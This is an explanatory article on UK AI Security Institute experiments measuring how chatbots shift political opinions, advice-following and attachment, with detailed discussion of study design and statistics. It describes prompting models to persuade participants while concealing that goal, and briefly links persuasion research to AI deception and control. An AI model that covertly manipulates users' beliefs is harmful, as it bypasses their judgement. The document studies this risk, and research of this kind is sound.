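# Government-run experiments on AI persuasion and reliance on chatbots

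## What government experiments on AI persuasion and reliance are

In government experiments on AI persuasion and reliance, a public body has members of the public talk with chatbots and measures how the conversation affects their opinions, donations, decisions to follow advice, or feelings of attachment. In the most common form, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats by text for about ten minutes with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has run experiments of this type since 2024.

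Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, followed this pattern closely. They recruited English-speaking adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and screened them with a short writing test. The chatbot tried to persuade each participant of a fixed stance on one issue from a politically balanced set of 707. Conversations could last from two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and one reply. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but most evidently stayed longer, since the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

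Other studies use the same basic design on a different scale. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people to use a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

### Random assignment and control groups

Unlike surveys, these experiments use random assignment. A computer decides by chance who talks with the persuasive chatbot and who goes into a control group that does not. With enough people, the two groups start out alike in age, politics, mood and everything else, so a difference between their final answers must come from the conversation or from chance, and statistics can put a bound on how much is due to chance. That difference, in percentage points of the scale, is the persuasive effect. Comparing each person's second answer with their first would measure the effect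 less well, because people also change their ratings for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as having had ten more minutes to think about the question.

A study's control group determines what question it answers, and the institute's researchers have used quite different control groups. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. This design, called an active control, removes the effect that chatting with any chatbot has on a person's answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared people who researched political topics with a chatbot to people who used a search engine. A tie in that trial means that chatbots inform people about as well as search does, but chatbots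 could still change what people believe.

In a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared people who got advice from a chatbot on health, careers or relationships with a control group who talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests. This let them estimate the effect of the advice beyond that of a friendly twenty-minute conversation.

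### The chatbot

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Developers first give the model general training, which provides its command of language and most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including how long its replies are, which requests it refuses and how readily it argues. A prompt is a simpler tool, a written instruction that accompanies the conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged.

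Experimenters can randomly vary all of this between participants, which nobody can do by watching people use chatbots at home. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues deployed 19 models and prompted them to use eight rhetorical strategies, including storytelling and heavy use of facts. They also post-trained some models to be more persuasive, using the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

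Kirk and colleagues instead changed a model's internal activity. They found a pattern of activity, called a "steering vector", that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted it in measured amounts. This gave them five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eagerly friendly, which they could test much like doses of a drug.

### Persuasion and manipulation, reliance and overreliance

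Persuasion means changing someone's attitude or behaviour through communication, whether or not the means are fair. Manipulation covers only influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A rating scale does not distinguish the two, because sound evidence and invented statistics can both move someone ten points. To show manipulation, researchers therefore also need to measure how people were influenced. In the 2025 political experiments, researchers did part of this by using language models and professional fact-checkers to count and grade 466,769 claims the chatbots made.

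The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, an undated statement of priorities, groups "overt persuasion, deception and manipulation" together as attempts to reduce a person's autonomy. This grouping seems too broad, because it would include a chatbot that argues for a tax policy with true and relevant reasons. Much of what the chatbots did in the experiments was at least meant to look like this kind of argument.

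Reliance means using a chatbot's information, advice or company as a basis for belief, action or comfort. Much reliance is harmless, and a chatbot nobody relied on would have little use. Overreliance is relying on a chatbot when its output is wrong or when the reliance harms the user. To show overreliance, a study has to establish that people relied on the chatbot and, separately, that its output was wrong or the reliance harmed them.

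In the personal-advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants two to three weeks later whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, and measured their well-being at the same time, so they could detect harm. They could learn much less about the effects of bad advice, because a second program checked every chatbot message during the conversation and replaced those it flagged as harmful. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it also removed most of the bad advice from the experiment.

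In the relationship trial, "reliance" has a narrower meaning. Kirk and colleagues measured it by whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. They treated it as one of four signs of attachment, along with sadness when conversations ended, a feeling that the AI understood them, and comfort in telling it personal things.

### The AI Security Institute

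The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the world's first publicly backed body of its type. It is a directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and reports having more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Much of their work is testing models, before and after release, for dangerous abilities such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

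On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that other programmes in his department were dealing with those subjects.

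Neither text mentions persuasion. The closest match is Kyle's promise in the press release to protect citizens from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". He also said that the institute's work would not change, which seems to have been true for this line of research. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their political experiments between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025, and the institute's name changed while they were collecting data.

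### Why a security body studies opinion and dependence

The institute's research agenda has six risk areas. Four sound like security topics: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, and "dual-use" science, which is research that can be used for harm as well as good. The fifth is societal resilience, and the sixth is human influence, which includes most of the work on persuasion and reliance. To qualify, a risk should have the potential to cause severe and widespread harm or to threaten national security.

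The institute studies human influence because it thinks that people are handing more of their decisions to AI systems, that this may let the systems steer people, and that steering large groups at once could unsettle a society. It also connects this research to its work on cyber-attacks and on keeping AI systems under control. Persuasion is part of social engineering, in which an attacker talks someone into giving up a password or opening a file, and an AI system that could read and deceive people would be harder to control. To study that ability, the institute's researchers designed a game in which a detective questions another player by chat and tries to work out the player's gender. An AI can play either role.

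These experiments are precautionary. In *How do AI models persuade?*, published in December 2025, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that there was "currently little evidence" of malicious AI persuasion at scale. It said the research was justified because this could change as the technology advances, and because safeguards should be based on measurements of what makes AI persuasive rather than speculation.

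Personal advice and companionship are less clearly within the institute's security remit, since no attacker is involved when a chatbot gives ordinary advice. The institute nevertheless included both in its planned work on human influence. There is some security argument for studying companionship, because an emotional bond with a chatbot could leave a user open to manipulation. The case for studying advice depends more on how many people could be affected. Luettgau and colleagues cite estimates that up to a tenth of the world's population regularly uses language models and that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice, so even a small average harm would reach many people.

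The institute places "widespread human overreliance" on AI in a different area, societal resilience, along with risks such as instability in markets where many AI agents interact. But it puts the political-knowledge trials by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues under human influence, even though they are about relying on chatbots for facts. The boundary between influence and reliance therefore depends partly on how the institute organises its teams.

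### The studies

Over time, the experiments have shifted from measuring what people report towards measuring what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants who said they would sign a petition could go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The contest with expert humans, also from 2026, added a comparison between AI and human persuaders, with participants facing one or the other. The humans included professional canvassers and champion debaters.

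| Study | Authors | Date of first preprint | People | Conversations or responses | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion experiments | Hackenburg and colleagues | July 2025 | 76,977 participants, by the preprint's count | More than 91,000 persuasive conversations | Agreement with political statements |
| Political-knowledge trials | Luettgau and colleagues | September 2025 | 2,858 in two sets of trials | Two research topics per person | Belief in true and false statements; trust; political views |
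| Personal-advice trial | Luettgau and colleagues | November 2025 | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation each, then a follow-up survey | Whether people followed the advice; mood and well-being |
| Month-long relationship trial | Kirk and colleagues | December 2025 | 3,534 (2,028 over four weeks, 1,506 with a single conversation) | 37,556 ratings on each daily scale, from the four-week group | Liking, attachment, psychosocial health |
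| Political-action study | Hackenburg and colleagues | April 2026 | 14,779 | 17,950 responses | Petition signing, donations, attitudes |
| Contest with expert humans | Hackenburg and colleagues | June 2026 | 6,923, not counting the human persuaders | 18,978 conversations | Political attitudes; real-money donations |

A preprint is a paper that researchers put online before a journal has reviewed it. A response is one recorded outcome, and one person can give several, which is why the political-action study has more responses than people. The political persuasion preprint's total of 76,977 participants is the sum of three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so anyone who took part in more than one would be counted more than once. *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) announced the journal version, which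 appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025.

The table covers only the main trials, not other work with human subjects. The researchers who studied political knowledge also surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. The researchers who ran the contest with experts first held a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive. Kirk and colleagues tested their five chatbots on 297 people before starting the month-long trial. The institute has also run the detective game and a survey of more than a thousand people about human-like behaviour in chatbots.

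All six studies in the table come from one British institute, AISI. University researchers co-wrote four of them, but Christopher Summerfield of AISI is an author of all six, and Kobi Hackenburg of four. The studies are better read as one research programme than as six independent confirmations. A weakness in a shared method, such as paying people to sit through a conversation they might otherwise abandon, would affect every study that used it. A comparable trial by another government's researchers would therefore add more than another British trial of the same size. Public bodies with relevant expertise include the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Australian government's behavioural economics team. AISI already shares its findings with the US government and with an international network of AI safety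 and security institutes.

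## How a persuasion experiment turns a conversation into a measured effect

Another government that wanted to repeat AISI's political experiments would have to make many small decisions about whom to admit, what to ask and which participants to compare, and each decision would affect the final number. The example of an imaginary participant, Anna, shows how Hackenburg and colleagues made these decisions in the first of their three 2025 experiments, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Her answers are invented, but the procedure is the one the researchers used.

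### Recruitment and the first rating

Anna finds the study on Prolific and takes the writing test, which asks for a few sentences about what she would change in the world and why. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scores her answer 1 if it is coherent and 0 if not, and only people who score 1 can continue. Even a bad wish can pass, such as hoping that everyone becomes poorer, but "i love dogs and cats" fails because it does not answer the question. The test keeps out automated accounts and people who type anything to get paid. It probably also keeps out some people who find writing hard, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable in a text chat.

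Anna then gives her age, gender, education and politics, rates her trust in AI, and answers two factual questions about Parliament. Another question, about her news habits, contains an instruction to choose a particular answer, which shows whether she is reading carefully.

A computer now picks a policy for Anna at random, in this case that the UK should invest in high-speed rail between distant cities rather than in local transport. She answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether she supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" answer, so that a high number always means support, and then average the three. If Anna answers 40, 65 and 45, the 65 becomes 35 and her score is 40. Reversing one question reduces the effect of people agreeing with everything, since someone who drags all three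 sliders to 100 scores 67 rather than 100. Finally, Anna explains her view in her own words.

### How the researchers chose the issues

Anna's policy was one of ten that the researchers took from YouGov polls. They wanted policies from different areas, with moderate public support. If 95% of people already backed a policy, even a brilliant argument could hardly raise its score. Four of the ten leaned towards Labour, four towards the Conservatives, and two were neutral.

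The researchers needed many more stances for the later conversations. They collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove those that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about individual people. This left 384. They also listed 15 policy areas, and GPT-4o divided each into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances for each sub-topic, adding another 360. After the researchers removed unclear or unsuitable items by hand, 697 stances remained, and the original ten brought the total to 707.

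The 697 stances are only roughly balanced politically, although Hackenburg and colleagues call the set balanced. By their own classification, 49.4% lean Labour, 31.1% lean Conservative and 19.5% are neutral. This imbalance does not bias comparisons between two chatbots, because random assignment gives both about the same mix. It could change the average effect if Labour-leaning positions were easier or harder to argue for with these participants.

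### Random assignment and the conversation

Anna has a 75% chance of a persuasive conversation, a 5% chance of reading a 200-word persuasive message instead, and a 20% chance of joining the control group. If she gets a conversation, the computer randomly chooses one of 13 models and one of eight persuasion prompts. In half of these conversations, the model also receives the participant's first score and written explanation. Because the computer makes each choice randomly and separately, the researchers can compare everyone whose chatbot told stories with everyone whose chatbot cited facts, whichever model they talked to.

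Random assignment determines which instruction a model receives, but the model may not follow it. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether models did by having GPT-4o read a random sample of 1,000 persuasive conversations and grade how strongly each strategy featured. The strategy the model had been told to use generally scored highest. No human checked the grades, and the researchers ask readers to "hold these specific estimates lightly".

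Suppose Anna gets a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o. The prompt tells the model to increase her support for high-speed rail, even if she already agrees, and not to reveal this goal. After two to ten turns, she answers the same three questions again, and her new score is 55. She also explains why her view did or did not change and rates the conversation.

### The estimate

Anna's score rose by 15 points, but this is not the chatbot's effect on her, because nobody can observe what she would have said after a different conversation. The researchers can only estimate an average effect across many people. To do this, they fit an equation to everyone's scores:

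after = a + b × treated + c × before + error

"Before" and "after" are a person's first and second scores. "Treated" is 1 for someone who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for someone in the control group, so b is the persuasive effect the experiment is meant to measure. The constant a is the predicted second score of a control participant whose first score was 0. The number c is how much the predicted second score rises for each additional point on the first. It is usually below 1, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The error is the difference between a person's actual second score and the one the equation predicts. The computer chooses a, b and c to minimize the sum of the squared errors, a method called ordinary least squares.

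Here is an example with invented averages for two large groups:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| Control | 50.0 | 51.0 |

The groups' average second scores differ by 10.8 points. But the persuasive group happened to start 2 points higher, and some of that head start would have lasted without persuasion. If c is 0.9, the head start accounts for 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, which leaves a persuasive effect of 9. The constant a is 6. For someone who starts at 40, as Anna did, the equation predicts a second score of 6 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 in the control group and 42 + 9 = 51 after the persuasive conversation. Anna's actual score was 55, so her error is 4.

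Random assignment would make the estimate right on average even without the first score. Adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise, because most of the differences between people's second scores existed before the conversation. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance in the second, which improves precision as much as nearly tripling the sample would.

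The researchers also calculate how much b would vary by chance if they repeated the experiment. For GPT-4o in the first experiment, their estimate of b was 8.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.93 to 8.93. To compare two prompts or two kinds of training, they usually compare the treated groups directly, without the control group.

The 2026 contest with expert humans needed a longer equation because participants could have several conversations and each human persuader talked with many people. Hackenburg and colleagues added terms for the policy and for the participant's number of previous conversations. They also gave each persuader and each participant a separate baseline. Without these baselines, twenty conversations with one unusually good debater would count as independent evidence about debaters in general, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

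### Why a 9-point effect does not mean that 9% of people changed their minds

The persuasive effect is an average distance on a scale, and very different patterns can produce the same average. Take 100 people and an effect of 9 points:

- All 100 could move up by 9 points. Only those who started between 41 and 50 would cross the midpoint from opposition to support, and if nobody started there, nobody would change sides.
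- Ten people could jump from 5 to 95 while the other 90 stayed where they were. Then 10% would have changed their minds completely.
- Fifty people could move up by 20 points, 20 could move down by 5 because the chatbot annoyed them, and 30 could stay put.

Researchers have to count the people who changed sides, because the average effect doesn't show how many did. In the 2026 contest, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, although the average effect of AI was only about 14 points. The 48% overstates how many opponents AI converted, because it compares people's answers before and after the conversation and so includes some who would have crossed the midpoint anyway, especially those who started just below it.

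Percentages can also mislead when they compare two effects. Hackenburg and colleagues write that a prompt to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt. The effect was 10.60 points instead of 8.34, a difference of just over 2 points on the scale.

### What the control group does

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues define the control group as people who had no persuasive conversation, though most of the group did chat with an AI. In the first experiment, about four-fifths chatted about a non-political subject, such as dogs, iPhones or office work, and the rest read a non-political text. In the second and third experiments, the whole control group chatted with GPT-4o.

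A control group that did nothing would let researchers measure how much a campaign would gain by getting people to talk to its chatbot. An active control instead separates persuasion from the effects of simply chatting with a machine. This works best when the two conversations demand similar effort, as they did in the first experiment, where participants wrote an average of 6.9 messages in persuasive conversations and 6.8 in control conversations.

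The control group's chat about dogs differs from Anna's conversation in two ways besides persuasion. First, Anna spent several minutes thinking about railways, which might change her view even if the chatbot said nothing useful. Some of this effect should cancel out across participants, because supporters of the policy might become more supportive and opponents more opposed. To separate it fully from persuasion, the researchers would need another control group that discussed the same policy with a neutral chatbot. Second, the one-sided argument for railways gave Anna a hint about which answer the researchers might like, and the control group got no such hint.

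### People who leave before the end

People who leave before the computer assigns them to a group do not bias the comparison, although their absence makes the sample less typical of the public. Leaving after assignment is more serious because it can bias the comparison. If a chatbot irritated the least persuadable participants so much that they quit, the results from those who remained would make it look more persuasive than it is.

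In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a final opinion. The rate varied between models. In the first experiment, 10.6% left after being paired with the smallest model, compared with 3.1% in the control group. In the second, the figures were 4.9% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for the control group. Dropout did not differ significantly between the eight prompts, so it is less likely to bias comparisons between prompts than comparisons between models.

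Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses with each missing second score replaced by the person's first score, as if those who left had not changed their minds. The effects became slightly smaller, falling from 11.80 to 11.46 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers report that all their main findings held.

The assumption is cautious but does not cover the worst case, since some people may have left because the chatbot had turned them against the policy. Even so, dropout this small could hardly explain a large effect. Suppose 3% of each group left and the effect among those who stayed was 9 points. If every treated person who left had fallen by 100 points and every control participant who left had risen by 100, which is practically impossible, the effect would still be about 2.7 points. But the same dropout could easily hide a real effect of half a point or produce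 a false one.

In the 2026 contest, 3.5% to 5.0% of participants left after being matched with a partner, and the main analysis excludes them. In two of the four experiments, people with an AI partner stayed more often than people with a human one, so Hackenburg and colleagues also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far such a difference could distort the result.

Suppose 96% of people paired with AI stay, and 94% of those paired with humans do. About 2% of those who stayed with AI would then have left a human partner, but the researchers can't tell which ones. They therefore calculate the effect twice, once without the highest-scoring 2% of the AI group and once without the lowest-scoring 2%, to get the lowest and highest plausible estimates. AI's advantage over humans remained above zero in both. The method assumes that everyone who would have stayed with a human would also have stayed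 with AI, which is plausible but impossible to check person by person.

### Counting and checking the chatbot's claims

The scores measure how much people's views changed. To study why they changed, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how many factual claims the chatbots made and how accurate those claims were. The 2025 persuasive conversations contained 668,823 chatbot messages, too many for people to check by hand.

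GPT-4o first extracted the claims from each message. The researchers told it to leave out common knowledge and to write each claim so that it made sense alone, including the country and date, because a claim like "The proposal would save £2 billion" is impossible to check without knowing which proposal it refers to. GPT-4o extracted the 466,769 claims this way, about seven for every ten messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), gave a brief reason and cited its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

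To test the method, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count and rate the claims in 198 messages. They averaged the two people's results for each message and compared them with the model's. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations between the two fact-checkers were lower, at 0.78 and 0.67. The model's figures are higher partly because averaging cancels some of each person's mistakes, but they suggest that the model did about as well as one could expect on a task where professionals disagree.

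These are good results, but two sets of scores can be strongly correlated even when one is consistently higher than the other. Suppose the fact-checkers rate four messages 35, 45, 60 and 75, and the model rates each 20 points higher. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the fact-checkers rate only two messages above 50, while the model rates all four above 50. The validation is therefore better evidence that one group of messages was more accurate than another than it is for the exact share of claims that were accurate.

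The researchers picked messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, and from no claims to ten. This tests the method across its whole range, but it also tends to raise the correlation, because it is easier to agree about extreme cases than about messages that are all fairly accurate. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test cannot show that the method works equally well on GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, whose claims might be more obscure. If the checker marked true but obscure claims as false because it could not find them online, a chatbot that used many of them would look less accurate than it was. GPT-4o was also checking messages from its own model family, so the checker and the chatbot could share factual errors.

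After each conversation, participants rated how much they felt they had learned, which gave the researchers a separate check on the claim counts, though not on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same link between information and persuasion when they used these ratings instead of the number of claims. The link is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk in how GPT-4o counts claims, although people who have just changed their minds may also be more inclined to feel that they learned something.

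## What a very large sample makes it possible to measure

About a hundred people are enough to detect whether chatbots can persuade when the effect is nine or ten points. Hackenburg and colleagues needed a far larger sample, 42,357 people, because they also wanted to compare chatbots, prompts and training methods with each other, and those differences are often a point or less.

### How many people an effect requires

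The chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size is its statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of reporting an effect when none exists. To compare two groups of equal size, they need this many people:

n per group = 2 × (2.8 × SD / effect)²

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores vary. The relevant SD in these experiments is the residual SD, the variation left in people's second scores after adjusting for their first.

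The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is how much an estimate typically varies by chance. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would miss it. For 80% of experiments to detect it, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger. With n people in each group, the standard error is SD × √(2/n). Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

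A standard deviation (SD) of 20 points is a reasonable illustration for a scale from 0 to 100. The published standard errors imply that the residual SD in the 2025 experiments was lower, between 15 and 16. In one comparison of about 19,300 people, the standard error was 0.22. If the two groups were the same size, the residual SD was 0.22 × √19,300 ÷ 2, or about 15.3. The table uses both 20 and 15.5.

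| Effect to detect | People per group, SD of 20 | People per group, SD of 15.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 38 |
| 3 points | 700 | 420 |
| 1 point | 6,300 | 3,800 |
| 0.43 points | 34,000 | 20,400 |

Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The last row shows the average gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personalising the chatbot's arguments. Detecting that gain would take about 41,000 conversations in total, and the study had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

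The study also includes an example of a sample too small to give a clear answer. In the second and third experiments, the researchers tested whether commercial chatbots such as GPT-4.5 became more persuasive when a reward model picked the most promising of several candidate replies. The second experiment, with about 4,000 people, gave an estimate of −0.08 points (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 0.88). The third, with about 17,800, gave 0.80 points (0.33 to 1.26). The reward model chose from 12 replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the selection of chatbots also changed, but the two results are compatible because 0.80 lies inside the earlier interval.

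If the true effect was 0.80 in both experiments, an experiment as precise as the second would fail to detect it about 63% of the time. With a standard error of 0.49, only an estimate of at least 0.96 would be significant, so any experiment that did detect the effect would exaggerate it. A sample of 4,000 people was too small for this question.

### How one conversation can answer several questions

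The computer chose Anna's model, prompt and personalisation separately, so her final score counts in three comparisons. An experiment that varies several things independently has a factorial design.

Researchers need about 3,800 people per option to detect a one-point difference between any two options when the standard deviation is 15.5. Three separate experiments would need 7,600 people for personalisation, 30,400 for the eight prompts and 49,400 for the 13 models, or 87,400 altogether. A factorial experiment could test all three with the 49,400 people needed for the models alone.

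In the first 2025 experiment, about 22,000 people had a persuasive conversation. If the computer had divided them equally, the smallest differences detectable with 80% power would have been roughly these:

| Comparison | Number of options | People per option | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised or not | 2 | 11,100 | 0.6 points |
| One prompt with another | 8 | 2,800 | 1.2 points |
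| One model with another | 13 | 1,700 | 1.5 points |
| One exact combination with another | 208 | 107 | 5.9 points |

Some models had many more conversations than others, so the precision of the estimates varies. The confidence interval extends half a point either side of the estimate for GPT-4o and about 1.3 points for the smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

The last row of the table shows the main limitation. A factorial experiment is good for estimating a prompt's average effect across models, but poor for estimating its effect with one particular model. The average may not be what a political campaign wants to know, since it includes small models that hardly persuade anyone, such as the smallest Qwen, which moved people by only 1.24 points.

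Interactions, where two methods combined have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects, are also hard to measure. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues combined the reward model with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a chatbot to imitate earlier conversations that had persuaded people. The standard error was 0.22 points for each method's own effect and 0.44 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the separate effects would have taken four times as many people. The researchers report no significant interaction, but the confidence interval runs from −1.11 to 0.60. Even with more than 19,000 people in this comparison, the reward model's effect could therefore have been a point smaller when combined with fine-tuning.

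### Why 76,977 participants became 42,357 people

On 4 February 2026, the journal *Science* corrected its description of the sample. The 76,977 "participants" were responses from 42,357 people. The abstract of the accepted manuscript gives the larger number, while the methods section gives the number of unique people, which the researchers got from Prolific's account IDs.

The count of 76,977 responses leaves out a second persuasive conversation, on a different set of issues, in the first experiment. The study therefore has more persuasive conversations than responses.

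On average, each person took part in 1.8 of the three experiments. If the 29,560 participants in the first were all different people, the second and third added only 12,797 new ones. The other 34,620 places in those two experiments, or 73%, went to people who had already taken part.

Several conversations with the same person are not independent evidence about people in general, as was also true of the debaters in the 2026 contest. The standard errors in the 2025 study allow answers to vary more in some groups than in others, but the basic method still treats each response as independent.

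The damage depends on how the computer assigns people who return. If Anna were unusually easy to persuade and always got the persuasive chatbot, her pliability would count in its favour every time. But the computer assigned her afresh in each experiment, so she was sometimes in one group and sometimes in another. Statisticians can express this approximately as a factor that multiplies the variance of the estimate:

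1 + (m − 1) × a × e

Here m is the number of responses per person, a is the correlation between one person's assignments, and e is the correlation between the same person's errors. When people are randomly reassigned for each response, a is about 0 and the factor is about 1, so the standard errors barely change. If people had stayed in the same group, with m = 1.8 and, say, e = 0.2, the factor would be 1.16 and the uncorrected standard errors would be about 7% too small.

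Repeated participants affect most of the study's estimates even less, because the researchers calculated them within one experiment, and often within one set of conversations, where each person appears once. The problem mainly affects results that combine several sets. One of these is the personalisation effect, which is also among the smallest, at 0.43 with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Under the pessimistic assumption that the study had only as many useful conversations as people, the interval would widen to between about 0.12 and 0.74, which is still above zero. The larger effects would also remain distinguishable from zero, so the correction changes the description of the sample much more than the conclusions.

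People who had already talked with a persuasive chatbot and read an explanation of the study afterwards might also be more wary the next time, or more comfortable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers used in all three experiments, had an effect of 8.43 points in the first, 8.45 in the second and 8.62 in the third. These figures give no sign that returning participants became harder to persuade. However, the first experiment covered only ten issues and the others a much larger set, so the different issues could have hidden a change in how easily participants were persuaded.

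### Whether only a state could do this

A large university project could probably have afforded the payments to participants. If Prolific participants earned £9 an hour and each session took 15 minutes, including the nine-minute conversation and the questions around it, 76,977 sessions would take about 19,200 hours and cost about £173,000. If Prolific charged another third in fees, the total would be about £231,000. At half or double the pay, it would be roughly £115,000 or £460,000. The pay, session length and fees are assumed, and the estimate leaves out the second conversations in the first experiment.

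Staff and computing would add to this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained and ran open models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and acknowledge using Isambard-AI, a national computing facility that the University of Bristol runs with government funding. The institute's parent department funded the project, as did the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that supported one of the university authors. Government money and computing clearly made the study easier, but organizations outside government can use both.

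More money can also enlarge the sample only up to a point, because Prolific has a limited number of UK adults who are willing to take part and can pass the writing test. Returning participants filled 73% of places, which suggests that the researchers were nearing this limit, although they could also have let people return because it was quicker. A government that wanted 200,000 different people would have to recruit many of them elsewhere.

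University researchers have run smaller experiments on the same subject. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for or against a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Two of the researchers, Hause Lin and David Rand, also worked on the AISI study. According to a referee's report in the article's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the US election experiment had over 2,000 participants and the Massachusetts one had 500.

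These samples were large enough to show that the chatbots could change people's choices. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8.43 percentage points higher when their chatbot had argued for him than when it had argued for his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. GPT-4o's effect in the first AISI experiment happened to be the same size, but its confidence interval was 7.93 to 8.93, compared with 5.06 to 11.79 in Canada. The smaller Canadian sample only partly explains the wider interval. The Canadian result also measures a yes-or-no choice, which varies more than a rating adjusted for an earlier rating, and it compares two chatbots that argued for opposing candidates.

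Lin and colleagues had more difficulty detecting smaller differences. In the United States, they compared the chatbot's effect on Trump supporters' likelihood of voting when it discussed policies and when it discussed the candidates' personalities. The estimated difference was 0.74 points, with an interval from −0.56 to 2.03, so the true difference could have been zero or substantial.

The referee also asked for a thorough comparison of language models and for an experiment that assigned persuasion strategies at random. The AISI study used its large sample for comparisons like these, but the university team could also make some of them when the differences were large. In Canada, for example, telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence reduced its effect on votes for Poilievre by 6.90 points (interval 2.85 to 10.96).

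Researchers outside the government programme have also surveyed very large samples. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a preregistered survey of 71,922 respondents. That is more people than in the AISI study, though a questionnaire is much simpler to run than tens of thousands of live conversations with 19 models.

AI companies could probably exceed all of these numbers. A company with millions of users could randomly vary its chatbot's instructions without recruiting or paying anyone, though it would still need users' consent and a way to measure their opinions before and after the conversations. An experiment of this size therefore probably doesn't require a state. AISI's contribution was to pay for a large, detailed comparison that others also had the means to make.

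### What a larger sample cannot fix

A large sample reduces random error but does not correct an error that affects everyone in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their participants were a convenience sample and did not represent the UK population. If Prolific users were three points easier to persuade than the public, recruiting ten times as many would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate for the public would still be three points too high.

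The researchers tried to correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, so that the sample matched the 2021 census on age, sex and education. The results were essentially the same. This is reassuring about those three characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for differences the census does not record, such as enjoying arguments with a chatbot or being willing to read long replies. The referee raised a related concern about the university experiments, that people who choose to spend several minutes talking with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments.

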